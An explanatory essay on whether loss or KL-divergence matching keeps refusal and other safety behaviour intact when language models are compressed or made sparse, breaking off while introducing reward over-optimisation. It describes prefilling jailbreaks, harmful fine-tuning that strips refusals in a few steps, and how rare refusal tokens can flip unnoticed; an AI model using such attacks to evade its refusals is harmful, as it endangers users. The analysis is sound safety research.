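# Does matching average loss preserve safety-relevant behaviour when a language model is restructured?

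## What is being matched, and which behaviours are at stake?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Developers often change a model's internal structure after training it. They round its numbers so that it fits on a phone, remove layers so that it runs faster, or cut internal connections so that researchers can follow what it computes. The original is called the *reference model* and the altered version the *restructured model*. Engineers commonly judge whether the restructured model can substitute for the reference model by comparing how well the two predict the same text.

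People often check a restructured model only for capability. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, points out that the chat models on laptops and phones are usually compressed copies of the model that the developer evaluated, and that a third party often makes the copy with a single command. People trust that the copy still refuses the same requests. How reasonable that trust is depends on what the predictive score measures and where in a model's output a behaviour like refusal occurs.

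### Average loss compares a model with a text

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes modern AI as mostly harnessing one simple process, the training of a predictor on a very large corpus. The score in that process is easy to work out by hand. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, does it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Show the model the first three words and note the probability it gave to the fourth. Do the same at every other position, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average. The result is the mean cross-entropy per token, or *average loss*, and its unit is the nat:

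L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | all tokens before xᵢ)

Suppose a model gives probability 0.1 to "really" after "I", 0.5 to "like" after "I really", and 0.2 to "chocolate" after "I really like". The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 2.303, 0.693 and 1.609, and their mean, the loss, is 1.535 nats. *Perplexity* is the exponential of that mean, here 4.64. A perfect predictor has perplexity 1, and a model that put probability 0.25 on every correct token would have perplexity 4, so people sometimes read perplexity as the number of equally likely choices. Raschka treats this only as an intuition, because real positions vary widely. In the example, the model was unsure at the first word and fairly sure at the second. A model that gave the same three words probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 would have the same loss.

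Average loss also depends on how it is measured. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* reports that GPT-2 large has a perplexity of 19.44 on a standard text cut into separate blocks, and 16.44 on the same text when the blocks overlap by half, which gives the model more context for each prediction. The loss differs by 0.17 nats even though the model is the same. Comparing a reference model with a restructured one is therefore meaningful only if both are evaluated with the same tokenizer, text and context window.

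A difference in loss that looks small can correspond to months or years of progress in pretraining. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, restructured the open model OLMo-7B, whose loss was 2.25, and set a target loss of 2.29. Their *loss tolerance*, the amount by which the restructured model's average loss may exceed that of the reference model, was 0.04 nats, enough to raise perplexity from 9.49 to 9.87. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss of OpenAI's base models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A difference of 0.04 nats is therefore nearly two years of progress at the older pace, or about three months at the newer one. OpenAI measured its models on its own code, so the comparison gives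 an order of magnitude at best.

Pachocki proposes perplexity as a common measure across developers that could inform shared safety standards. Perplexity is a good measure of how capable models are becoming, but it does not necessarily show whether two versions of one model behave alike. Raschka says that it does not directly measure safety, and that a few kinds of token can have very high losses while the overall figure looks reasonable.

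### KL divergence compares a model with a model

Loss looks only at the probability of the token that actually came next. All the other probabilities at that position can move freely, provided they add up to the same total. *KL divergence* takes them all into account. For one position, with P the reference model's probabilities and Q the restructured model's, the definition that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give is

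KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary.

Suppose the text is again "I really like" and the vocabulary has only three words. The reference model gives "chocolate" 0.2, "music" 0.5 and "you" 0.3. The restructured model gives "chocolate" 0.2, "music" 0.3 and "you" 0.5. If the text continues with "chocolate", both models have a loss of 1.609 at this position, so comparing their losses doesn't reveal the difference. The KL divergence does, at 0.10 nats. The most probable word has also changed from "music" to "you", so a program that always picks the most probable token would write a different sentence.

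KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only where the two sets of probabilities agree. Differences at one position therefore cannot cancel differences at another, although they can in the average loss. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that a compressed model's token log-probabilities looked like the original's with symmetric noise added. Such noise cancels out in the average, so it leaves perplexity unchanged however large it is. The paper recommends reporting KL divergence alongside perplexity.

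If the text is a random sample from the reference model, the restructured model's excess loss on it equals, in expectation, the KL divergence between the two models. This equality fails on text that people wrote, such as a web corpus. There, the restructured model can match the reference model's loss by predicting some parts of the text better and others worse.

In *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026), all the models tested kept their original benchmark accuracy as long as KL divergence stayed below 0.01, which gives an idea of what counts as a small divergence. The benchmarks covered reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, code and retrieval, but not refusal. A reported KL divergence is also usually a mean over many tokens, so it can hide a large change at a few of them. It has no sign, so a shift of probability towards refusing can have the same KL divergence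 as a shift away from it. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, found that another distance, total variation, tracks changed decisions more closely than KL divergence does.

### What can change inside a model

Most current language models are transformers. They rely on *attention*, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and on weights, which are large tables of learned numbers.

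**Sparser attention.** Each token normally attends a little to every token it can reach. Draye and colleagues removed more than 99% of these links by training the model further while keeping its loss near a target. *Structural fine-tuning* is further training like this, which changes how a model computes and only incidentally the information it stores.

**Quantization** stores each weight at lower precision. At 4 bits, as Kaya explains, every weight takes one of sixteen values, and the copy is about a quarter of the original's size. The usual methods work directly on the finished weights, without further training. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) reports that a small chat model's perplexity rose from 11.66 to 11.68 after one 8-bit rounding, to between 12.74 and 13.32 at 4 bits depending on the method, and to 31.14 at 3 bits. Even the largest 4-bit increase is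 0.13 nats in loss, less than the difference that the overlapping blocks made for GPT-2.

**Pruning.** One sets individual weights to zero or deletes whole layers. Some engineers stop there; others follow with *recovery training* to win back what the cut cost. (Barez and colleagues also describe transformers that developers make sparse during their original training. Those have no finished reference model behind them, so the question of preservation does not arise in the same way.)

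**A different attention mechanism.** Standard attention keeps a record of every earlier token, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. Linear attention compresses those tokens into a state of fixed size. In *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026) replaced 27 of the 36 attention layers in two open models with linear attention. After a first stage that only aligned the new layers with the old ones, the converted model wrote coherent text that was inaccurate and irrelevant. Restoring most of the abilities took about three billion tokens of training. Raje and colleagues also found that earlier converted models did well on benchmarks that score likelihood but fell far short of their originals on long inputs.

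**Distillation into a new structure** trains a *student* model with the new design to reproduce the next-token probabilities of the original, its *teacher*, usually by reducing the KL divergence between them. Conversions to linear attention typically use this method. In the common version, the student trains on a fixed set of texts and never has to continue from its own mistakes. Raje and colleagues attribute the failures on long outputs largely to this. Average loss has the same limitation as a test, because it also scores the model on text the model didn't write.

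Much of the evidence on safety comes from quantization, which only rounds the model's weights, so any change in behaviour comes from the rounding. Structural fine-tuning changes the model's structure and also trains it, and the training may repair behaviour or damage it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, cite earlier findings that even harmless training data can weaken a chat model's refusals. Results on quantized models are therefore good evidence that behaviour can change even when average loss is matched, but weaker evidence about how often this will happen after structural fine-tuning.

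### The behaviours at stake

*Refusal* means that a model declines a request that would do harm if fulfilled, such as one for instructions on breaking into someone's house. Researchers give the model a list of harmful requests and measure the *refusal rate*, the share it declines. Qi and colleagues used 330 harmful instructions from eleven areas of misuse and had another model, GPT-4, judge whether each reply was harmful. Such results depend on the judge. Kaya's automatic judge agreed with human labels on 78% to 90% of replies, depending on the model.

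The opposite error is *over-refusal*, measured as the share of harmless requests that the model declines. Kaya measured it on 250 safe prompts and on 210 more that were harmless but written in the style of an attack. The refusal and over-refusal rates need to be considered together, because a model that declined every request would have a perfect refusal rate but be useless.

A *jailbreak* is an input or manipulation that gets a model to do what it would otherwise refuse. Some are cleverly worded prompts. Another kind, *prefilling*, forces the opening words of the reply, so the model has to continue from something like "Sure, here is". Resistance to jailbreaks can change while the refusal rate on plain requests stays the same.

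Bias, meaning systematic differences in how a model describes or treats people of different groups, also matters. So does behaviour in rare or unfamiliar situations, since an ordinary test corpus contains few or no examples of them. To see any of these behaviours, one has to measure a *slice*, a subset of inputs or tokens of one kind, on its own.

### Refusal sits in the first few tokens

Developers add most of a model's refusal behaviour in post-training. Pretraining on a large corpus produces a *base model*, which has learned only to continue text. Post-training turns it into a chat model, using example answers and rewards for replies that people prefer. Qi and colleagues found that the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% and 85.4% of the harmful instructions they tested, while the chat versions did so for 0% and 2.1%.

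Post-training had mainly changed how the chat models began their replies. About 96% of their replies to these instructions opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I am unable". When Qi and colleagues forced the *base* models to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", their rates of harmful replies fell to 2.1% and 1.0%, though these models had no safety training. A model that has learned from ordinary text will usually continue a refusal once it has started one. Forcing the chat models to begin with the first tokens of a harmful answer raised their rate of harmful replies from near zero to over 50%. The KL divergence between chat and base model, measured along harmful answers, was also much higher at the first few tokens than later on.

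Qi and colleagues attribute this to how the model is trained. People who write example answers do not write refusals that begin halfway through a harmful reply. In the reward stage, a model that has already learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful beginning, so training almost never penalises it for continuing one. The resulting refusal behaviour is easy to undo. Fine-tuning the Llama chat model on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps, and changed its token probabilities most at the start of the reply.

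The numbers come from small open models of 2023 and 2024, and the depth of refusal depends on the training recipe. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) still described reliance on the first few tokens as a limitation of most current methods. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), by contrast, reports a training procedure that suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th token of a reply 2.7 times as strongly as the standard procedure did. Deeper refusal might also survive restructuring better, but the experiment did not test that.

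For models with shallow refusal, a few tokens can determine whether a reply is safe or harmful. One refusal that Qi and colleagues quote is 325 tokens long, but its safety depends mostly on the opening words, "I cannot fulfill". Average loss over a web corpus gives such tokens almost no weight, if the corpus contains them at all.

Let M be a reference model, M′ a restructured version of it, C a text corpus, and ε a small loss tolerance such as 0.04 nats. Suppose the average loss of M′ on C exceeds that of M by at most ε. What does this imply about the refusal rate, over-refusal, jailbreak resistance and biases of M′, and about its behaviour in situations that are rare in C?

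## How is a model restructured while its loss is held fixed?

Engineers usually change a model first and measure its loss afterwards. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026, first posted in December 2025), Draye and colleagues instead included the loss tolerance in the training problem when they made attention sparse. The resulting model is therefore the clearest case of an M′ whose average loss was deliberately held fixed.

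Draye and colleagues wanted a model whose workings people can read. In an ordinary transformer, a researcher who asks which earlier word led to a prediction often finds dozens of paths, each contributing a little to it. They illustrate this with a tiny transformer that adds two-digit numbers. Both the ordinary and the sparse versions get the sums right, but the ordinary version scatters information about each digit over all positions, while the sparse version attends first to the digits it has to add and then to any carry.

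### A gate on every attention link

An attention head computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. To find how much token i should take from token j, the head divides the dot product of i's query and j's key by the square root of the number of entries in a key. The softmax function turns the results for all j into weights that add up to 1, and the head uses those weights to sum the value vectors. Softmax never returns exactly zero, so a penalty on the weights would leave many small ones, and information would keep flowing through them.

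Draye and colleagues put a gate Aᵢⱼ on every link. The gate is either 1 (open) or 0 (closed), and training draws it at random with

P(Aᵢⱼ = 1) = σ(qᵢ · kⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The head then multiplies each attention weight by its gate. Suppose keys have 64 entries and a token's query has dot products of 3, 0 and −4 with three keys. Ordinary attention would give the three tokens weights of 0.475, 0.327 and 0.198. Their gates open with probabilities 0.95, 0.50 and 0.02, so the third token's gate is almost always closed even though its attention weight is about a fifth. If only the first gate opens, the head passes on 0.475 times the first token's value and nothing from the other two.

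The quantity that training reduces is the *expected* number of open links, which is the sum of the gate probabilities:

E|A| = Σ σ(qᵢ · kⱼ)

In the example, the expected number of open links is 0.95 + 0.50 + 0.02 = 1.47. This number changes smoothly with the weights, so training has a slope to follow, which the actual number of open links lacks because it jumps between whole numbers.

The gates reuse the model's existing queries and keys, so the reference model's trained weights load unchanged. The model's output changes immediately, however, because a link with a dot product of 0 is now closed half the time. Draye and colleagues could have added a constant that starts all gates open, but they found this unnecessary because the models regained their original performance within a small number of training steps. The loss therefore rises at first and then comes back down, but this does not show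 whether the model's original predictions have also returned.

### A price on every link

With the gates in place, the training problem fits on one line:

minimise Σₗ E|Aₗ| subject to CE ≤ τ

Here l runs over the layers, CE is the average loss on the training text and τ is the target loss. The gate and the constraint both come from *SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024), which presents a model that predicts how balls, paddles and vehicles will move. Lei et al. had found that a fixed penalty on links was hard to set, because too high a penalty left the model with no links.

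The method for solving the problem is older. Rezende and Viola (2018), in *Taming VAEs*, devised an algorithm called GECO for variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and rebuild it. GECO combines the objective and the constraint into one expression:

Σₗ E|Aₗ| + λ (CE − τ)

The number λ, a Lagrange multiplier, works as an exchange rate between loss and links. Training alternates between two steps. It adjusts the model's weights to make the expression smaller, and then it adjusts λ according to whether the loss is above or below the target:

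new λ = old λ × exp(η (CE − τ))

The step size η sets how fast λ changes. Rezende and Viola use a moving average of the gap between loss and target so that one unusual batch does not change λ sharply. The exponential keeps λ positive.

Draye and colleagues list a step size of 0.01 and a target loss of 2.29 for OLMo-7B; the other numbers in this example are invented. Let λ, the weight on the loss, be 3,000, and suppose that a small shift in the model's weights would close 10 links and raise the loss by 0.004 nats. Closing the links would lower the training objective by 10, but the higher loss would raise it by 3,000 × 0.004 = 12, so training does not make the shift. The loss is currently 2.26, which is 0.03 below the target, so the update multiplies λ by exp(0.01 × −0.03) = 0.9997. This lowers λ to 2,999.1, which is not enough to change the outcome. After a thousand updates with the same gap,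 λ is about 2,222, the loss term rises by only 8.9, and the ten links close. If training then overshoots and the loss stays at 2.31, the gap is +0.02. Another thousand updates raise λ to about 2,714, and a similar shift would then increase the loss term by 10.9, so training would no longer make it.

When the loss is below the target, λ falls and training pushes harder for sparsity, and when the loss is above it, λ rises and training returns to improving predictions. In the OLMo run, the pressure towards sparsity grew slowly while the loss stayed at the target. When the loss spiked at around 100,000 steps, the pressure eased automatically until the model had recovered.

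This procedure tends to use the whole loss tolerance, which matters for safety. As long as the loss is below τ, training favours closing links more and more strongly, so the finished model ends up at the limit the constraint allows. Draye and colleagues choose that limit for practical reasons, since a tight target slows training and a looser one speeds it up at some risk to performance.

The other is that τ is a constant, so it affects the weights only through λ. At any given step the weights simply follow a weighted sum of two numbers, the link count and the average loss. Suppose a link matters for one request in a million. Its effect on the average is tiny, and training will close it unless something else in the model depends on it. (How large a change in a rare behaviour a given tolerance permits is a matter of arithmetic, which the next section works through.)

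Rezende and Viola designed GECO to give up precision in this way. Some of their autoencoders reconstructed images more precisely than the eye can detect, at the expense of compression. Setting a tolerance let them give up that extra precision to compress the images better. They also tried several constraints, including pixel error, similarity of visual features and the accuracy of a digit classifier, and found that the choice strongly affected the images. The algorithm preserves whatever the constraint measures. It can also handle several constraints at once, each with its own multiplier, so a separate constraint on safety data could be added. Draye and colleagues used a single constraint, on average loss.

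### What the sparse models kept

Draye and colleagues applied the method to two pretrained models. They retrained all 124 million parameters of GPT-2. For OLMo-7B, they used LoRA, which trains only compact additions to the weight matrices and so needs less computing power.

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | OpenWebText | Dolma |
| Tokens per sequence | 64 | 512 |
| Loss of the reference model | 3.48 | 2.25 |
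| Target loss τ | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Loss after training | 3.501 | 2.287 |
| Links still active | 0.22% | 0.44% |

One version of the paper gives OLMo-7B's reference loss as 2.24. Both models finished within 0.01 of their targets, so they used nearly all the tolerance.

In a sequence of 512 tokens, where each token can attend to itself and every earlier token, a head has 131,328 possible links. If the 0.44% is a share of these, about 580 remain, slightly more than one per token. A GPT-2 head has 2,080 possible links across its 64 tokens and keeps about five, so most tokens in most heads of that model attend to nothing.

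Barez and colleagues suggest that many attention patterns may be redundant noise, since so little attention is enough to keep the loss fixed. They contrast this with weight-sparse transformers, in which training sets all but the largest weights to zero after every step, and greater sparsity generally reduces performance. But the experiment shows only that these patterns are redundant for average loss on a particular corpus. Elsewhere in their survey, they warn that components outside the main mechanism for a behaviour may still handle edge cases or make the computation more robust. Attention links that did this would also look redundant in this experiment.

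Draye and colleagues tested the sparse OLMo model on some of the benchmarks that OLMo's developers had used for the original, and its scores remained comparable across the tasks. This is better evidence than loss alone, because a benchmark requires the model to get particular answers right. But it is evidence only about capability, and only on tasks that someone thought to include.

The constraint also applied only to sequences of at most 512 tokens, while a conversation with a chat model can run to many thousands. Sparse attention is likely to cause problems first on long inputs. Draye and colleagues added a long-context test, but it is preliminary and, like the benchmarks, measures capability.

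### The same loss through different circuits

The main purpose of the work was to find *circuits*, the small sets of components that produce a given behaviour. The search uses pairs of prompts. One prompt might begin "The demonstrations lasted from the year 1363 to 13", where a correct continuation is a number above 63. The other prompt changes only the first year, to 1301, so lower numbers are also correct. Researchers run the model on the first prompt, replace one component's activity with its activity on the second, and record how far the preference for a correct answer drops. They rank the components by the size of this drop and add them in that order, largest first, until the set accounts for 90% of the preference.

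The sparse models needed up to four times fewer attention heads than the dense ones, and up to a hundred times fewer links between components. In the one exception, the sparse GPT-2 needed more heads than the original when Draye and colleagues ranked components over many prompts of the year task together. They suspect that it uses different circuits for different instances of the same task. If so, a model can become simpler on each prompt while replacing a general rule with special cases, and testing it on a few prompts would then be less informative about its behaviour on others.

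The sparse model does the same tasks as the dense model at nearly the same loss, but mostly through different circuits rather than trimmed versions of the dense model's. The two models' important heads overlapped by 40–50%, but their important links overlapped by only 5–10%, compared with the 2–5% expected by chance.

Draye and colleagues reply that the method is meant to change the circuits. They want training to find a simpler way of doing the task, which a smaller copy of the original's tangled circuits would not provide. This is a good answer for someone who intends to study or deploy the sparse model in its own right, but it helps less if the goal is to carry conclusions from one model to the other. An explanation of the sparse model's circuit does not explain the reference model, and a safety evaluation of the reference model cannot be extended to the sparse one by assuming that both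 use the same mechanism.

Models with different mechanisms can still behave identically, just as two programs can sort a list in different ways and always return the same result. But a difference in mechanism removes a reason to expect agreement on inputs that nobody has compared. *SPARTAN* gives a small example from traffic data, where a sparse and a dense model predicted vehicle movements almost equally well, with errors of 0.52 and 0.51. Removing vehicles that had no influence on the outcome changed the dense model's error by 33%, but the sparse model's by less than 22%, so sparsity was an improvement in that case. Both models learned the task from scratch, so neither is a restructured version of the other. Still, this difference could not be seen from their almost identical errors on the ordinary data.

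### Does the added KL term keep behaviour unchanged?

Draye and colleagues added the KL divergence between the reference model and the sparse model to the training objective. They write that this makes training more stable and "ensures that the behaviour of the model remains unchanged". The claim about behaviour is the only one they make that goes beyond loss and benchmarks.

Such a term certainly helps, since it also penalises changes that don't affect the loss. How much it preserves depends on the text it is computed on, which the paper does not specify. It was presumably computed on the same training batches as the loss, which contain web text and similar material in pieces of at most 512 tokens. If so, the term keeps the sparse model close to the original on average over that material, but barely constrains refusals if they rarely occur there.

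The KL term also constrains training less than the loss does. The loss must stay below τ, and λ rises until it does. The KL divergence has no threshold of its own, so training can allow a larger divergence to get fewer links. "Encourages" would therefore be a fairer word than "ensures" for the term's effect. The published list of training settings doesn't give the term's weight either.

The claim could not have covered refusal, because GPT-2 and OLMo-7B are base models without refusal training. Draye and colleagues do not report refusal rates, over-refusal, jailbreak tests, measures of bias or any other safety evaluation. That is understandable in a paper on interpretability. Its statement on wider impact recommends checking sparsity together with preserved performance and interpretability, but does not mention safety behaviour. The November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues, which Draye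 co-wrote, describes attention-sparse and weight-sparse training side by side and mentions no safety test of either.

### The nearest experiment with refusal

The study that comes closest to filling this gap is by Lin, He and colleagues (2026), in *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models*. They worked with four chat models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, which they selected for having no built-in safety alignment. They first taught these models to refuse by fine-tuning them on 5,000 examples, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. Then they restructured what the fine-tuning had added:

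W = W_base + M ⊙ ΔW

W_base denotes the weights before fine-tuning, and ΔW the change fine-tuning made to them. M is a mask of ones and zeros that keeps some entries of ΔW and deletes the others. A mask of all ones gives the fine-tuned model, and a mask of all zeros gives the original model. Training minimizes the number of ones in the mask subject to a limit on the loss, adjusting a multiplier much as GECO does.

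Lin and colleagues measured refusal rate, the share of harmful output and attack success, along with two capability benchmarks. They report that the sparse versions preserved the behaviour learned in fine-tuning. They also computed KL divergence on replies written by the fine-tuned model, counting only the reply tokens. This checks refusal much more directly than KL on a general corpus does.

This is encouraging, but the limit was on loss over the safety examples themselves. Half of the prompts in that average were harmful requests, so a model that stopped refusing would have exceeded the limit at once. The result is evidence that refusal can survive restructuring when refusals make up a large part of the average. The outcome could be quite different with a limit on web-text loss, because web text contains almost no refusals.

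Lin and colleagues also found that training the mask and the weights together gave 2.4 to 2.9 times the sparsity of training the mask alone. Restructuring of this kind therefore involves retraining, so that the remaining weights can compensate for the deleted ones. Retraining can also change any behaviour that the loss constraint does not cover.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have made a chat model's attention sparse while keeping its average loss on general text near the original level, and then measured how often the model refuses. Draye and colleagues would like to see the method tried next in supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the two stages in which chat models usually learn to refuse.

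## How far can a rare behaviour move without moving the average loss?

Draye and colleagues allowed OLMo-7B's average loss to rise by 0.04 nats. How much a rare behaviour can change within that tolerance depends mostly on how rare it is, and the calculation is little more than a weighted average.

### Splitting the average

Divide the tokens of a corpus into two groups. A share p belongs to the slice of interest, for example the opening words of refusals, and the remaining 1 − p is everything else. The average loss is the weighted mean of the two groups' losses, so a change in it splits the same way:

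Δ = (1 − p) Δ_common + p Δ_rare

Δ is the restructured model's average loss minus the reference model's, and the other two terms are the same difference within each group. If the tolerance requires Δ ≤ ε, then

Δ_rare ≤ [ε − (1 − p) Δ_common] / p

Suppose the slice is one token in a thousand and the model predicts the common tokens exactly as well as before. With ε = 0.04, the loss on the slice can rise by 0.04 / 0.001 = 40 nats. Even a 5-nat rise divides a token's probability by about 148, which takes it from 0.9 to 0.006.

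Such a change is possible even with a tolerance of zero. If the loss on the common 99.9% of tokens falls by 0.005 nats, the average falls by 0.999 × 0.005 = 0.004995 nats. A rise of 4.995 nats on the remaining 0.1% cancels this exactly, leaving the two models with the same average loss. Further training on the corpus could well lower the loss on common tokens by 0.005 nats, so such cancellation is a particular concern with structural fine-tuning. Rounding or deleting weights without retraining gives a model less opportunity to improve on the common tokens.

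Loss cannot fall below zero, which limits how much improvement on the common tokens can offset a rise on the slice. If the common tokens start at a loss of 2.25, as OLMo's roughly do, predicting them all perfectly would offset a rise of about 2,250 nats on the slice, so the limit is too high to be useful.

The exchange rate of 999 to 1 also has a counterpart in how models learn. When training has converged, no small change to the weights lowers the average loss any further, so the slopes of the two groups' losses cancel:

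(1 − p) g_common + p g_rare = 0

Here g is the gradient of a group's loss, which gives the direction of weight change that raises the loss fastest and how steeply it rises. With p = 0.001, the rare group's gradient is 999 times as long as the common group's and points the opposite way, unless both are zero. Any tiny step that lowers the loss on common tokens therefore raises the loss on rare ones 999 times as much. Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, state the general result that smaller groups have larger gradients at such a point. They pruned a model that classifies photographs of faces by ethnicity. Accuracy on the largest group, 42% of the photographs, barely changed and even rose under heavy pruning, while accuracy on the smallest group, 7%, dropped drastically.

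The exact ratio doesn't carry over to chat models, because their training stops short of a true minimum and they learn refusal and web-text prediction from different data. But a group that contributes little to the average loss still has little influence on where their training settles.

### What a bound on KL divergence adds

Now suppose the tolerance applies to the mean KL divergence between the models. It splits in the same way:

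(1 − p) D_common + p D_rare ≤ ε

KL divergence is never negative, so the common tokens can contribute zero at best, and

D_rare ≤ ε / p

Limiting average divergence improves on matching loss because better predictions elsewhere can no longer offset worse ones in the slice. Any divergence on the common tokens also leaves less room for divergence in the slice. If the common tokens account for 0.03 of the 0.04 nats allowed, the maximum divergence in the slice falls to a quarter of what it was.

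The bound is still weak for small p. At one token in a thousand it is 40 nats, as before, and at one in a million it is 40,000. At p = 0 there is no bound, because a kind of input that never occurs in the corpus adds nothing to either average, whatever the restructured model does with it. The sparse OLMo's training, for example, included no positions beyond the 512th. Sampling can have the same effect, since a slice that makes up one token in a million of a large corpus has about a 90% chance of being missing from a test sample of 100,000 tokens drawn at random.

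Zhang (2026), in *When Compression Scores Cannot Decide*, derives the same limit for pruning, using groups of equal weight. Four groups with damage of 4, 0, 0 and 0 have a mean of 1, as do four groups with damage of 1 each. From the mean alone, one can conclude only that the worst group's damage is at most four times the mean, or G times the mean for G groups. Since each group's share is 1/G, this is the ε/p bound again. A tighter bound requires further information, such as a guarantee that no group suffers more than twice the mean.

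Zhang also shows that no fixed rule based only on average loss can reliably identify which of two pruned models has the worse-off group. Take two pruned models, each with one of the two patterns of damage, and swap the patterns. The averages stay the same, but the worse-off group is now in the other model. A rule that uses only the averages gives the same answer before and after the swap, so one of its answers is wrong. Scores that measure each group separately but only within one layer fail on similar pairs of cases, as do scores that measure the curvature of the loss along a path between models.

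The last of these failures also occurred in an experiment. A curvature score was very reproducible, giving nearly the same ranking on two halves of the data (a correlation of 0.906), but it measured the wrong thing. It predicted gains of about 16% over two alternative ways of pruning, while the model it selected was 6.0% worse than one and 7.7% worse than the other.

A lower KL divergence does not guarantee a lower loss either. Zhang removed a quarter of the experts from OLMoE, a model whose layers contain many small networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. The test text had four groups: general text, rare code, rare knowledge and text labelled for safety. Choosing which experts to remove by repeatedly measuring the average KL divergence lowered the worst group's divergence by 15.8% compared with the best fixed score. Yet the worst group's loss rose by 0.366 nats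 over the original model's, against 0.316 with a fixed score. Selecting at each step for the worst group's divergence left that divergence 32.7% higher than selecting for the average did. Measuring groups separately is necessary, but greedily minimising the worst group's divergence is a poor way to use the measurements.

### A refusal reversed within the tolerance

The ε/p bound becomes more concrete for a single decision. Suppose a harmful request arrives, and the reference model gives a probability of 0.99 to opening its reply with a refusing token and 0.01 to any other opening. In the restructured model these are reversed. The KL divergence at this position is

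0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.01) + 0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.99) = 4.549 − 0.046 = 4.50 nats

The divergence of 4.50 nats counts only the shift in probability between refusing and other openings. If the probabilities also shift within either group, the divergence is larger. With a mean tolerance of 0.04 nats per token and no divergence anywhere else, the reversal stays within the tolerance if such positions make up less than 0.04 / 4.50 = 0.0089 of the tokens, or about one in 113.

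The table gives the lowest refusal probability that the tolerance allows at other shares, assuming that the reference model's refusal probability is 0.99 and that every position in the slice changes equally.

| Share of tokens in the slice | Ceiling on the slice's KL (nats) | Lowest refusal probability allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.4 | 0.64 |
| 1 in 20 | 0.8 | 0.42 |
| 1 in 100 | 4 | 0.017 |
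| 1 in 1,000 | 40 | practically 0 |

Many systems can behave differently without a complete reversal. If a program always picks the most probable token, its output changes when the refusing opening falls from 0.99 to 0.49 and a single compliant opening takes the remaining probability. That adds only 0.66 nats of loss, which is within the tolerance at shares up to about one in 16.

Refusal openings are far rarer than this in ordinary use. Suppose one conversation in a hundred ends in a refusal and replies average 300 tokens. Then one reply token in 30,000 opens a refusal, and reversing every refusal opening would add 0.00015 nats to the mean KL divergence.

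A per-token average can hide the change even when it is measured only on refusals, so the opening tokens need to be measured separately. Suppose that, in the 325-token refusal from Qi and colleagues, the restructured model reverses only the opening choice between refusing and complying. Given the refusal's opening token, it predicts the other 324 tokens exactly as the reference model does. The opening token contributes 4.50 nats, so the mean KL divergence over the reply is 4.50 / 325 = 0.014 nats. On a corpus made up entirely of such refusals, the restructured model would pass a tolerance of 0.04 nats, although it now refuses only about one request in a hundred.

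### How one token redirects a reply

This example relies on the rest of a reply following from its opening. A language model predicts each token from the text so far, including the tokens it has already written, so a different opening changes the input to every later prediction. Loss and KL divergence computed on a fixed text don't capture this effect, because the model is given the original opening even if it would have written a different one.

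For example, Qi and colleagues forced base models to begin their replies with a refusal. The words "I cannot" alone cut the rate of harmful replies to 16.4% for Llama-2-7B and 8.7% for Gemma-7B, with no change to the weights.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, measured how strongly the opening of a reply constrains a model's predictions for the rest. They took 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, and recorded the probability that two base models gave to each next token in the replies. For both kinds of reply, this probability rose sharply after the first few positions and then stayed at around 0.5, which is high for open-ended text, where many wordings would be acceptable.

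Training on whole refusals mainly changes the first few tokens, because the push it gives to a token's output score is proportional to one minus the token's current probability. A refusing opening with probability 0.01 gets a push of 0.99, while a later word with probability 0.99 gets a push of 0.01. Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for both common ways of training refusals, assuming that later tokens are almost certain. Measured probabilities of 0.5 support that assumption only loosely, but the result fits the pattern in Qi and colleagues' data. It means that the training itself concentrates refusal in a very small share of the tokens.

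Other kinds of text have turning points too. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 on seven tasks and found many replies in which changing a single token led to very different text afterwards. Some of these tokens looked trivial, such as a space. *Forking Fast* (2026) stops a worked answer at each token, generates many continuations from there, and records the final answers. The mix of answers stays stable or drifts slowly over long stretches, then jumps, sometimes after a single token. With few continuations, it is hard to tell a real jump from sampling noise. These experiments did not study refusal, but they show that a token can affect the outcome far more than its weight in the average loss suggests.

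### Rare replies that do great harm

So far every refusal has counted equally. If some replies do far more harm than others, a small KL divergence may be an even weaker guide to the expected harm.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a result of this kind about reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model to earn high scores from a second network that imitates human ratings. They usually add a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model, to keep the trained model from drifting into replies that the ratings never covered. Kwa and colleagues asked whether a small divergence guarantees that the average score stays close to the starting model's.

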